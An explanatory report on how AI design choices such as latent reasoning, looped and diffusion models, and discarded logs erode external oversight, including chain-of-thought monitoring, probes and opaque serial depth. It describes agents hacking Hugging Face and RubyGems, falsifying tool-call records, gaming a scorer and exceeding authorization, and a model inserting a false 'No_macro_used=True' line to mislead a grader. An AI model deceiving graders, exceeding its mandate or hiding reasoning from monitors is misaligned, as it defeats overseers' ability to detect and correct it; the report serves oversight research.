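# Architecture Choices That Reduce External Oversight of AI Systems

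## What outside overseers can see of an AI system

External oversight of an AI system means that people outside the team that built it detect or reconstruct what the system did and why. They rely on evidence such as the text the system produces, the actions it takes, the records on the developer's servers and, in some cases, the numbers inside the model. How much of this evidence exists depends on the system's architecture, which here means the model, the software that serves it to users and the software that turns it into an agent. Developers often change all three, mostly to make systems more capable, faster or cheaper to run, and some of these changes also remove evidence that outsiders rely on.

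### How a model produces text

A large language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are typically a word or part of a word. Software splits the input into tokens and turns each one into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer transforms them. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This whole run is called a forward pass. The serving software picks one token and adds it to the input for the next pass, so an answer of 500 words takes several hundred passes.

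Inside each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the current token draw on earlier ones. For every token, the layer computes a key vector, which determines how relevant that token is to later ones, and a value vector, which holds the content that attention carries forward. The serving software stores these vectors in the KV cache so that it does not have to recompute them at every step. A model with 80 layers might store 8 keys and 8 values per token in each layer, with 128 numbers in each key or value. That makes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840 numbers per token, or about 330 kilobytes at two bytes per number. A transcript of a million tokens therefore takes up a few megabytes as text but about 330 gigabytes as cache, which gives developers a reason to keep the text and discard the cache when the session ends.

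Most leading models now write long reasoning text, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer or act. This practice began as a way to improve performance. One forward pass allows only a limited number of computing steps, but a model that writes down an intermediate result can build on it in later passes. The benefit to overseers, who can read the text, is accidental. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, treats the text as a real but imperfect and possibly fragile opportunity for oversight. Nothing guarantees that the text is complete or that it matches the computation that produced the answer.

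An agent is a model running in a loop. To use a tool, the model writes text in an agreed format that names the tool and its inputs, such as a terminal command. A program around the model, called the harness, recognises the format, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input as text. The model then runs more forward passes and may call another tool, and the loop can repeat thousands of times. The harness also records the tool calls and their results in the action log.

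The harness, meaning the software around the model, can also cause failures. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) give the example of a programming agent that fails to fix a bug because the harness doesn't show it every error message. An investigator who had only the model's reasoning text would probably blame the model. For this reason, Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep system documentation and information about the system's tools, as well as activity logs.

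### What the evidence is for

The most immediate purpose is monitoring during use, in which a monitor watches an agent at work and can block an action or call in a person. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, the typical monitor is now another frontier AI system that reviews the agent's actions and reasoning text. Monitorability is how well such a monitor can catch misbehaviour. Access to reasoning text helps a good deal. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, found in its experiments that monitors with this access outperformed monitors that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

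Auditors test a model before release for dangerous abilities and unintended tendencies, and they often report a pass rate. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post from the UK institute, defines the common measure Pass@k as the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k separate attempts. Pass@k does not record how the model reached a solution, so an agent that finds the answer in a leftover file gets the same mark as one that solves the task as intended. Auditors can tell the two apart only by reading the transcripts.

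Investigating an AI incident requires knowing why the system acted as well as what it did. The post *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code monitoring it. The deletion would look the same in the action log whether the model was confused, perhaps while trying to make a program run faster, or meant to escape monitoring. A simple filter that holds destructive commands for a user's approval would be enough for a confused model, but a model that meant to escape monitoring would get around the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive measures.

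Interpretability research is longer-term work. It studies activations to find out how a model represents and processes information. It also provides the other three activities with white-box methods, which are tools that read a model's internal numbers. The simplest is the linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect, for example, whether the model is handling a request about weapons.

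### Who is outside, and what they get

No outsider is entitled to all the access that an AI system's developer has. The developer has the weights (the numbers set during training), the training history, the raw reasoning text and the server logs. Its staff can rerun the model with a changed input, save the activations and ask the engineer who wrote the harness what a log entry means.

Among outside overseers, government institutes get the closest view of an AI system. The UK institute tests frontier models before deployment, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* refers to two years of such government-led testing. Third-party evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, work under agreements with developers that set what the evaluators may see, for how long, and what they may publish. Customers usually get the outputs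 and the logs of any tools they run themselves, and often get a summary of the reasoning instead of the raw text.

Courts are the last overseers to examine an AI system. They have more power than any evaluator because they can compel a company to hand over records, but only records that still exist. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine legal accountability. The incidents they list include an attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems in May 2026, which independent researchers uncovered only months later. A delay of that length is harmless if the logs still exist when it ends.

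### Four losses, and why they can be quiet

Design changes can take evidence away in four different ways.

*Evidence never written* refers to work the system does without producing a readable record. The clearest case is latent reasoning, in which a model carries out many steps in its internal activations and writes only the conclusion.

*Evidence written but not kept* existed in readable form until the harness or the server dropped it. For instance, an agent on a long task may replace its earlier context with a short summary. If the harness saves only the summary, the original is lost.

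Investigators can test a record of an AI system's behaviour by replaying it, which means running the recorded input again to check that the system produces the recorded output. Replay fails when the developer has withdrawn that version of the model, when nobody saved the random choices behind each token, or when the serving software computes slightly different numbers under a different load. Without replay, investigators can't test the record or run the most useful experiment available, which is to change one instruction and see whether the behaviour changes.

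*Evidence that cannot be interpreted* exists in full, but people cannot read it. For example, an agent can store a memory as vectors that remain intact on a disk, even though no one can tell what the memory contains.

The remedy depends on which kind of loss a design causes. More storage solves a retention problem, but it doesn't help with reasoning that the model never wrote down, which calls for a different design or indirect tests. Keeping a frozen copy of the model and its settings makes replay possible. Interpreting vectors that are currently unreadable will require better interpretability research. A developer's refusal to share a record can obstruct oversight just as much, but the developer can quickly reverse it.

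Any of the four losses can be quiet, meaning that a developer adopts the change for speed, cost or capability and nothing in the outputs reveals it. If a company stopped showing its customers any reasoning, they would notice the same day. If it instead moved part of the reasoning into the model's internal numbers, the answers might stay as good or get better, benchmark scores would hold, and the remaining text would still look like reasoning. The developer may not have intended to conceal anything or even noticed the loss, since a team that measures only latency and accuracy will see only that both improved. Outsiders are even less likely to notice, because outputs are most of what they can examine.

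The industry accepts the general point. The Frontier Model Forum, a body that the large AI developers set up, warned in an issue brief that technical and commercial pressures could end the ability to monitor models' reasoning. The brief also describes this ability as one consideration among many, which others may override. Its example is process supervision, which trains a model on its reasoning steps and might make the model safer but its reasoning text less trustworthy. A developer may sometimes be right to accept such a loss of evidence, but it can only make that judgement if it has noticed the loss.

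### The UK institute's "Loss of Oversight"

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) is the broadest survey of these risks. It draws on a literature review, the team's own analysis and interviews with 25 experts from frontier developers, government, non-governmental organisations and universities. It covers five sources of evidence: model behaviour, reasoning text, internal activations, memory, and training that makes models more honest about themselves. For each, it describes which properties of current systems the evidence depends on, how those properties could weaken and what could preserve them. It lists more than twenty "degradation pathways".

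Taylor, the lead author, explained the ratings in a summary for the forum LessWrong. Severity describes how badly a pathway would damage its source of evidence if it came about, on four levels from low to extremely high. "Extremely high" means substantial damage with no clear fallback. Likelihood is the chance that the problem reaches the listed severity before AI fully automates AI research and development. The chance that it appears in any form must be at least as high. Likelihood ratings follow the probability yardstick of British intelligence analysts, on which "likely" means a 55–75% chance. Neither rating covers AI systems far beyond human ability.

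The central claim is that oversight currently depends on properties that AI models need not have. Today's models reason in readable text, have only a limited ability to game their evaluations, and represent much of what they process in ways that people can partly decode. UK AISI's companion article, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says that existing techniques largely work on today's systems, but that the pressures on oversight could compound. It also says that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the relevant properties.

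Taylor and colleagues concede that each pathway is uncertain and base their conclusion on all of them together. This reasoning is sound up to a point. If ten independent pathways each had a 20% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be about 89% (1 − 0.8^10). But the real pathways are not independent, since several share causes such as heavier training or a shift to new architectures. Shared causes make it more likely that no pathway occurs, but also more likely that several occur together, which is worse for anyone who relies on one source of evidence to back up another. Even if one pathway does occur, oversight as a whole may still work reasonably well.

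The ratings are also judgements rather than measurements, and the interviewees disagreed on important points. They split on whether latent reasoning will displace written reasoning at all, and on whether monitoring actions alone, with safeguards that block or undo suspicious ones, would prevent enough harm. Someone who thinks written reasoning won't be displaced, or that monitoring actions would be enough, has much less reason to worry.

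Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues have since tracked the properties that make models monitorable, using the institute's tests of unreleased models (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). In December they reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### What investigators could establish about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must break into a target program through one specified vulnerability. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another ended up sharing an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents'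 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an unusually full account of the records they worked from.

This case was favourable for gathering evidence because the agents reasoned and communicated in text, and OpenAI had kept most of their reasoning and messages. The investigators obtained about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million message board entries, most of which were fragments of files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to request each dataset. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it limited the published account to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning, while the private version had over a hundred. The investigators stated that they had mentioned every redaction important to their conclusions.

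The investigators' understanding changed as the dataset grew. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied around 280 transcripts, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators sampled messages from the board, tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it, and found that most of those agents were missing from the set. After a larger check, OpenAI estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the attack-related activity. The final set covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The investigators learned only from that set that some agents had falsified records of their own tool calls, in at least 96 transcripts. A report based on the first selection would have missed this, and its readers could not have detected the omission.

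The reasoning text was most useful for showing why agents were downloading private data from Hugging Face. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, and this seemed to be the main motive for around 60%. Roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts, though the downloads alone would suggest that most wanted answers to their tasks. An AI model made these classifications and the investigators had no time to check them closely, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

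Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of their tasks, and they could have submitted it for full marks. Instead, they carried on for days, which would have been very hard to explain from their actions alone. Their reasoning shows that they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer reached by the wrong route, although OpenAI was running no such check.

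The text also showed that agents knew they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did. An action log would not have shown that they had considered it.

Even so, gaps remained, and they match the four losses fairly well. Restarts of the agents' isolated machines erased an estimated 3–4% of their activity after they had found the board, and some transcripts broke off early. The investigators could not question or replay the main model, a research system that made up about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The agreed scope did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, but no outsider could have tested that without the model. Some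 reasoning was too terse to decipher, so the investigators marked their guesses and left out one passage. Agents also seemed to assume that the scorer would ignore their reasoning text, and the investigators could only guess why.

One gap in the transcripts was the time of each action, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct within the time and computing available. The investigators instead estimated these times from moments when an agent saw a clock, for example by running a command that prints the date. To check the method, they hid known times and estimated them from neighbouring ones. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours.

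The causes of the behaviour in training were out of scope too. Under METR's own proposal for such inquiries, investigators would check whether they could trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, and a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The three investigators in this case had six days. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using about $400,000 of free computing credit. Copies of the same model had made up the other 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. They never caught it lying, but they wrote that they were not confident they would have noticed.

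## Architectures that reason without writing it down

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could establish the agents' motives because the agents had worked through their plans in text. Several newer designs let a model do more of its reasoning without writing text, which is called latent reasoning. Most of them carry this reasoning in opaque state, numbers that pass from one step to the next and can't be read directly as human language. The designs differ a good deal in how much reasoning they hide and in what could still be logged.

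### The narrow channel between tokens

At the end of a forward pass, an ordinary model's top layer holds a long vector called the hidden state. The serving software discards this vector once it has picked a token, and the next pass starts from the token alone. In a model with a vocabulary of 2^17 tokens, one token carries at most 17 bits. A hidden state of 8,192 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, holds 131,072 bits. Passing on the hidden state therefore gives a channel with roughly 7,700 times the capacity of a token.

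The KV cache also carries information forward, but a layer can read only what lower layers computed for earlier tokens. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai et al., 2026) calls the cache's contents "depth-frozen" for this reason. Suppose a model has 80 layers and an intermediate result first appears in layer 60. Later tokens can use that result only in the roughly 20 layers above it. To process the result through all 80 layers, the model has to write it down. Long reasoning in an ordinary model must therefore pass through text at intervals.

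Capacity is only an upper limit on what a channel carries. A network treats many slightly different vectors alike, so most of the 131,072 bits make no difference to the next step. Wang and colleagues add random noise to the hidden state during training so that the model learns to tolerate small errors, and this noise erases fine distinctions that the raw bit count includes. The channel also carries useful information only if training rewards the model for putting it there, which sometimes doesn't happen.

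### Feeding the hidden state back

Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, is the best-known early design. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, gave a model two modes. Let hₜ be the hidden state at position t, uₜ₊₁ the input to the next pass, and e(x) the embedding of token x, which is the vector that stands for it. In ordinary mode the software picks a token xₜ₊₁ using hₜ, and the next input is

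uₜ₊₁ = e(xₜ₊₁).

In latent mode the software skips the token and the next input is

uₜ₊₁ = hₜ.

Special markers open and close latent mode. Between them the model produces no tokens, so a log can keep only the vectors.

A pretrained model is not used to receiving hidden states in place of embeddings, so Hao and colleagues trained it in stages. They first trained it on written solutions. In the maths experiments, they then replaced the first written step with two "continuous thoughts", then the first two steps with four, and continued until no written steps remained. The training loss covered only the remaining text, so the vectors had to help the model predict what followed but did not have to encode the steps they replaced. In CODI, a later method, the latent model instead learns to match the hidden states of a teacher that reasons in words. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026)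 reproduced both methods on models of up to four billion parameters.

A model in latent mode visibly stops writing. The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues, by contrast, writes a token at every step and feeds back the hidden state as well:

uₜ = (A hₜ₋₁) ⊙ σ(B e(xₜ)).

Here A and B are learned matrices, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The token turns parts of the hidden state up or down. The total number of sequential steps grows no faster than in an ordinary transformer, but many more of them can run in a row without passing through text. Overseers would find this harder to notice than Coconut because the transcript looks complete.

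It also complicates replay, because rerunning the saved tokens leaves out the hidden states that accompanied them and so produces a different KV cache. Wang and colleagues found a workaround that processes the whole transcript several times, each time using the hidden states from the previous pass. After three passes, the rebuilt cache differed from the original by about 1.2%, and the model's top choice for the next token matched the original at 99.88% of positions. Anyone with the saved text and the weights could therefore recover most of the hidden channel. The test covered only four maths solutions, averaging 420 tokens, so it doesn't establish whether errors build up over much longer transcripts. Even at the same rate, a transcript of a million tokens would contain about 1,200 disagreements.

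Two papers from November 2026 extend the idea. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* adds a transformed hidden state to the token's embedding, without a gate. *Attention Latent Feedback* also feeds back the outputs of individual parts of the network, so the next step can use more of what the previous step computed.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer does its extra work before each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one from three groups of layers. An opening group P turns the text x into vectors e. A core block R then runs r times, and a closing group C turns the final state into probabilities p for the next token:

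e = P(x)
s₀ = random noise
sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, 2, …, r
p = C(sᵣ)

The core block receives the original input e on every loop, which keeps the process stable. P, R and C contain two, four and two layers, so with 32 loops the model applies 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although it stores only eight.

In its basic form, this design keeps the narrow channel because the state starts afresh from noise for each token. Long reasoning still has to go through text, though the model can do more computation between tokens. Geiping and colleagues also tried starting each token's loops from the final state of the previous token. This worked without further training and reduced the number of loops needed per token by one or two. An operator could therefore open a Coconut-like channel by changing the software that serves the model, and an auditor would see no new weights.

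The first two training runs failed, showing that a model can have a large hidden channel without using it. In the first, the hidden states of all tokens became nearly identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore the incoming state, and its predictions were equally good after one loop or 32. Changes to the network's normalisation and a much lower learning rate fixed the problem in the third run.

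Loops also take time and memory. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), each loop adds a full pass through the shared block, and standard software stores a separate set of keys and values for each one.

### Mixtures of words and invented words

Soft thinking needs no training. The software feeds back an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, instead of picking one token. If the model gives "add" a probability of 60% and "multiply" 40%, the next input is 0.6 × e("add") + 0.4 × e("multiply"). *Soft Thinking* (2025) reported higher accuracy and shorter outputs in maths and coding, and argued that the mixture lets a model explore several lines of reasoning in parallel.

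A few months later, researchers at Baidu tested that explanation in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) and found that models mostly follow the most probable token in a mixture, so the rest has little effect. Adding randomness to the mixture improved results across eight benchmarks. The mixtures also stay within the range spanned by ordinary embeddings, which helps explain why a model can process them without being trained to. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) links the same restriction to a weakness in which reasoning can degrade or become repetitive when the model receives an unfamiliar mixture. Soft thinking limits oversight only slightly, since a log could record the most probable tokens and their weights at each step.

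In abstract chain of thought, a model reasons in tokens that people cannot read. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, gave a model 64 new tokens with no meaning and let it write up to 128 of them before answering. Each token carries at most six bits, so a full sequence carries at most 768 bits, fewer than a short paragraph of English. An overseer could easily log the entire sequence but would not know what it meant.

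Ramji and colleagues gave the tokens a use by first training the model on a problem, a written solution, a string of invented tokens and an answer, in that order. The model could use the written solution when producing the invented tokens but not when producing the answer, so anything useful in the solution had to reach the answer through the tokens. The researchers then trained the model to produce the tokens from the problem alone and used reinforcement learning to reward sequences that led to good answers. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 90.6% to 82.8%. Their order evidently matters, but this result alone does not show what the tokens mean.

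### Text diffusion

A text diffusion model drafts a whole block of text at once and then revises it. It starts with a fixed-length sequence of random tokens. On each pass, the model predicts the token at every position, keeps its high-confidence predictions and replaces the others with random tokens. If only tokens pass from one revision to the next, the software can save every draft for an overseer to read in order, but the record of the intermediate reasoning is lost if the software saves only the final draft.

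DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind adapted from its 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, adds a latent channel in which every position passes on a vector along with the tokens. As in soft thinking, the vector is an average of token embeddings weighted by their probabilities. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes how this lets the model revise an answer it has already written, which an ordinary model can't do. When asked to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and to give the answer first, DiffusionGemma wrote 9, filled in its reasoning later in the text, and then changed the answer to 8. A reader of the final text would see no trace of the 9.

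### What the designs have gained

The attraction is usually better answers for the same number of tokens, or equally good answers for fewer. The main head-to-head results are mixed:

| Design and tester | Model | Benchmark | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, Hao and colleagues | GPT-2 | GSM8K (school maths) | 34.1% | 42.9% with written reasoning |
| Coconut, Hao and colleagues | GPT-2 | ProsQA (logic) | 97.0% | 77.5% with written reasoning |
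| Looping, Geiping and colleagues | 3.5 billion parameters | GSM8K | 9.0% | 1.8% for a twin without loops |
| Abstract chain of thought, Ramji and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 90.8% | 92.6% with written reasoning |
| Full bandwidth, Wang and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | GSM8K | 73.1% | 68.4% for a standard transformer |

Coconut's win on ProsQA is weaker evidence for latent reasoning than it looks, because nearly all the gain must have come from the staged training. When Hao and colleagues replaced the continuous thoughts with identical "pause" tokens that carried no message, the model still scored 96.6%, and with nothing in their place it scored 95.5%. The continuous thoughts did help on GSM8K, where pause tokens reached only 24.1%, but written reasoning beat both.

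The looped model outperformed its twin partly because it used more computing, with 132 layers per token against the twin's eight, so the comparison is not a fair measure of efficiency. Both models had been trained on 180 billion tokens of text when they were compared. After 800 billion, the looped model scored 34.8% on GSM8K, or 42.1% under more lenient marking. OLMo-2, an open model with twice the parameters and five times the training text, scored 66.2% under the lenient marking.

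Abstract chain of thought has the most striking reduction in tokens. On MATH-500 the model used an average of 144 tokens per problem, including the answer, against 1,671 for written reasoning. On AIME 2025, a harder mathematics competition, it scored 24.4% against 25.6% for written reasoning and still used 3,438 tokens. At most 128 of those could be invented tokens, so if the count includes the answer, as it does for MATH-500, over 3,300 were ordinary text. The comparison left Qwen's own "thinking mode" off, so it did not test the method against the strongest written reasoning available.

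The full-bandwidth result is the most important of these for oversight, because the design adds less than 1% to the computation per generated token. Its GSM8K score in the table exceeded the 70.1% of a standard model trained on a trillion tokens, two and a half times as many, though that model scored higher on the coding test HumanEval, 50.0% to 48.8%. Training took about 1.5 times the usual computation for the same text. Before instruction tuning, the model tended to write shorter reasoning when it used the hidden channel. The effect was weaker after tuning, possibly because the tuning examples came from models that reasoned entirely in text.

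DiffusionGemma is appealing because it is fast. It usually finishes a canvas in 12 to 16 passes, whereas an ordinary model needs one pass per token. But the models in the table have at most eight billion parameters, and frontier developers would want evidence from much larger ones.

### Can people read latent reasoning?

Overseers can recover some of the reasoning that a model does in vectors. Hao and colleagues converted some of Coconut's continuous thoughts into their nearest tokens and often found intermediate values from the calculation. Three studies from 2026 test the limits of such methods.

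Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared written and latent reasoning directly. They gave small models questions with and without a hint such as "I think the answer is 1020", and counted a model as relying on the hint if it switched to the hinted answer. Monitors saw only the hinted version and had to detect that reliance. All four models came from Llama-3.2-1B. One reasoned in text, one answered directly, and two used latent reasoning, through CODI and a variant called SIM-CoT. At first the models differed widely in how much they relied on hints, and some showed no reliance, so Ferreira and colleagues trained all four to use them.

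In maths, latent reasoning was almost as easy to monitor as text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, a monitor that read the written reasoning scored 0.89 on a new dataset. Probes trained on internal activations scored 0.87 and 0.85 on the two latent models. The text was useful largely because the final answer often contradicted the calculation. The answer did not match the last step in 79% of the cases where the model relied on a hint, compared with 4% of other cases. In commonsense questions, the text rarely gave such a clue, and monitors that read it scored only 0.64 on new data. The probe scored 0.74 on CODI but 0.53 on SIM-CoT, barely better than guessing.

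Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access matter more than whether the reasoning is written or latent. That holds for the narrow question they asked. Their best probes read activations at the answer, where the hint's influence can be detected even if nobody understands the steps before it. When Ferreira and colleagues tried to turn the latent steps into words, the results for commonsense questions were mostly unreadable fragments.

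Engels and colleagues studied a much larger model, DiffusionGemma, and tested whether its vectors contain anything that words could not express. Before each revision, they reduced the vectors to a few likely tokens per position, keeping either the top eight or only those with a probability above 3%. The model kept its scores in coding, maths and science under both limits. On 800 real user prompts, more than 85% of the tokens above the 3% threshold were guesses at the final text, matching the exact words or closely related ones at that position or nearby.

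The longest unreadable chain of computation in DiffusionGemma is up to 28.6 times as long as in the corresponding Gemma 4 model if nobody can read the vectors, but 1.1 times as long if the vectors are readable. Engels and colleagues also found that monitors did about equally well on the two models, even though DiffusionGemma wrote less.

One exception was a test in which DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the next numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". The 3 was essential to the reasoning, but a monitor could have seen it only in the intermediate drafts. The monitoring tests also ran over many canvases, and DiffusionGemma passes only finished text from one canvas to the next. This probably made it easier to monitor than a model that reasons within a single long canvas.

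*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method developed at Anthropic that aims to translate any activation into prose. One copy of the model receives an activation and writes a description. A second copy reads the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild, so nobody has to supply correct translations. The rebuilt activations captured 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

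Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. In one case, Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros but used one anyway, and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. Its written reasoning did not explain why, but the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about how to mislead a grader. In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed the model fixating on the idea that the user was Russian, which led the team to faulty training data that explained the behaviour.

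The descriptions also often report names or quotations that are not in the input, and the rate of false claims did not fall with training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes over details, and give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. To check whether descriptions reflect what drives the model, they edited one and used the change to alter the activation. In a test with rhymes, the model's output changed as intended about half the time. All these experiments used models that reason in text, so the descriptions may not be as accurate for continuous thoughts.

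### Why these tools are weaker than readable text

A probe can detect only what its maker thought to look for. Ferreira and colleagues could train theirs because they had thousands of examples, which they labelled by running each question twice. Investigators found the Hugging Face agents' mistaken belief about their scorer by reading free text, and it is hard to imagine anyone training a probe for that belief in advance. Natural language autoencoders can reveal unexpected ideas, but their output can also include made-up ones, so an investigator has to tell the two apart, ideally with another method.

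Outsiders can read a transcript if the developer shares it, but probes and autoencoders require the model's activations, which usually stay on the developer's servers.

The good results so far come from vectors that stayed close to language. DiffusionGemma's vectors are averages of word embeddings by construction, and CODI was trained to imitate a model that reasons in words. Engels and colleagues warn that a different architecture, or a large amount of reinforcement learning that rewards only outcomes, could make the vectors much harder to read. Ferreira and colleagues add that a model might learn to fool a probe if training penalises what the probe detects. Larger models, which matter more, may therefore also be harder to read, though none of these studies measured how readability changes with size.

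Text is also an incomplete record, as the macro case shows. An overseer with both the activations and the text can catch things that neither reveals alone. A good probe score doesn't justify giving up the text, because the score covers only behaviour that someone already knew how to label.

### Will latent designs displace written reasoning?

The experts whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* disagreed on this, and the technical literature supports both sides. Engels and colleagues put the case for displacement: writing a token discards most of what the model has just computed, so developers have a standing incentive to keep that information. Generating tokens also takes time and money, and using nine tenths fewer would matter to any company that serves millions of users. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) adds that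 a vector can carry several possible continuations forward, whereas a token commits the model to one.

The traditional objection to latent reasoning is that it is slow to train. In ordinary pretraining, the whole text is known in advance, so the hardware can process thousands of positions at once. A continuous thought cannot be computed until the previous pass has finished, so Coconut needs n + 1 sequential passes to train on n thoughts. This is manageable for six thoughts but would be extremely slow for ten thousand. A developer with a fixed budget could instead train a larger ordinary model or use more training data, so latent designs have to outperform those options.

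The full-bandwidth work weakens this objection. Wang and colleagues process the whole text in two or three passes, handling all tokens in parallel within each pass and feeding the hidden states into the next. They do this only in the last quarter of pretraining. With only one or two passes, the feedback became unstable over longer runs, but using three passes for 3% of training batches stabilised it. They haven't solved the problem for reinforcement learning, which leading reasoning models depend on. Calculating how likely a model was to produce a stored answer can require replaying its hidden states one token at a time, and their proposed training shortcuts are untested.

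A second argument against displacement is that models already reason very well in language, because they learned from so much human writing. Finding something better may therefore take a lot of training. In two experiments that support this, latent reasoning worked only after the model had trained on written reasoning. Without staged training on written solutions, Coconut scored 14.4% on GSM8K, slightly worse than the 16.5% of a model that did no reasoning. Abstract chain of thought trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 82.0% on MATH-500, against 82.4% for the model before any training.

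Latent and written reasoning can also complement each other. The looped model still did better on GSM8K when it wrote out its steps. Text can grow with the problem, while a single hidden state has a fixed size. Latent reasoning therefore seems more likely to reduce how much models need to write than to replace writing completely. Looping, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses, would fit that pattern.

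For oversight, the size of the shift away from written reasoning matters more than whether the text disappears. The most informative experiment would be to train a large full-bandwidth model with reinforcement learning on its own reasoning and compare its text with that of an ordinary model of equal ability. Wang and colleagues suggest this kind of training as future work because they think it might keep the reasoning short.

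## Measuring how much reasoning can go unwritten

Before training a model, a developer can work out the longest chain of computation its design allows between one piece of readable text and the next. Researchers call this length opaque serial depth. It roughly indicates how much reasoning the model could do without writing it down, although a trained model may use only part of that capacity.

### Counting steps in a circuit

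*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, by Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind (2026), uses a measure from complexity theory (the study of how much computation different problems require). The paper treats a neural network as a circuit of simple gates. Each gate combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on one another can work at the same time, so depth counts only the steps that have to happen in sequence. Counting gates instead of layers avoids having to decide what counts as a layer, which is often unclear.

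In a language model, most of the depth comes from long sums. To add eight numbers, a circuit can add them in four pairs, add the four results in two pairs, then add the last two. This takes three steps because 2³ = 8. A sum of n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, so a million numbers need only 20 steps.

Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also limit the circuit's size, because a table listing the answer to every possible input would be shallow but absurdly large. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, so researchers construct any circuit that works and publish its depth as an upper bound.

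To measure opaque serial depth, someone has to mark the points in the circuit where people can read the intermediate result, such as the tokens of a chain of thought. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through a marked point. In an ordinary model, this path is only about as long as one forward pass, because information in the KV cache can move only to higher layers.

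### What counts as readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues let whoever uses the definition judge which points in the computation are interpretable, and suggest two ways to do so. One is to test whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the contents of a point alone. This gives direct evidence but requires a trained model. The other is to ask what training optimised the point to do. If training made it imitate human writing, its contents probably mean what a human reader would take them to mean.

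Redwood Research turned the training-based approach into a rule in September 2026. The current version is by Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. A point counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce its output there by imitating material that people understand, which can include code and images.
- Virtually all the possible outputs are tokens that acquired their meaning from that training, or markers with a plain meaning, such as "end of text".
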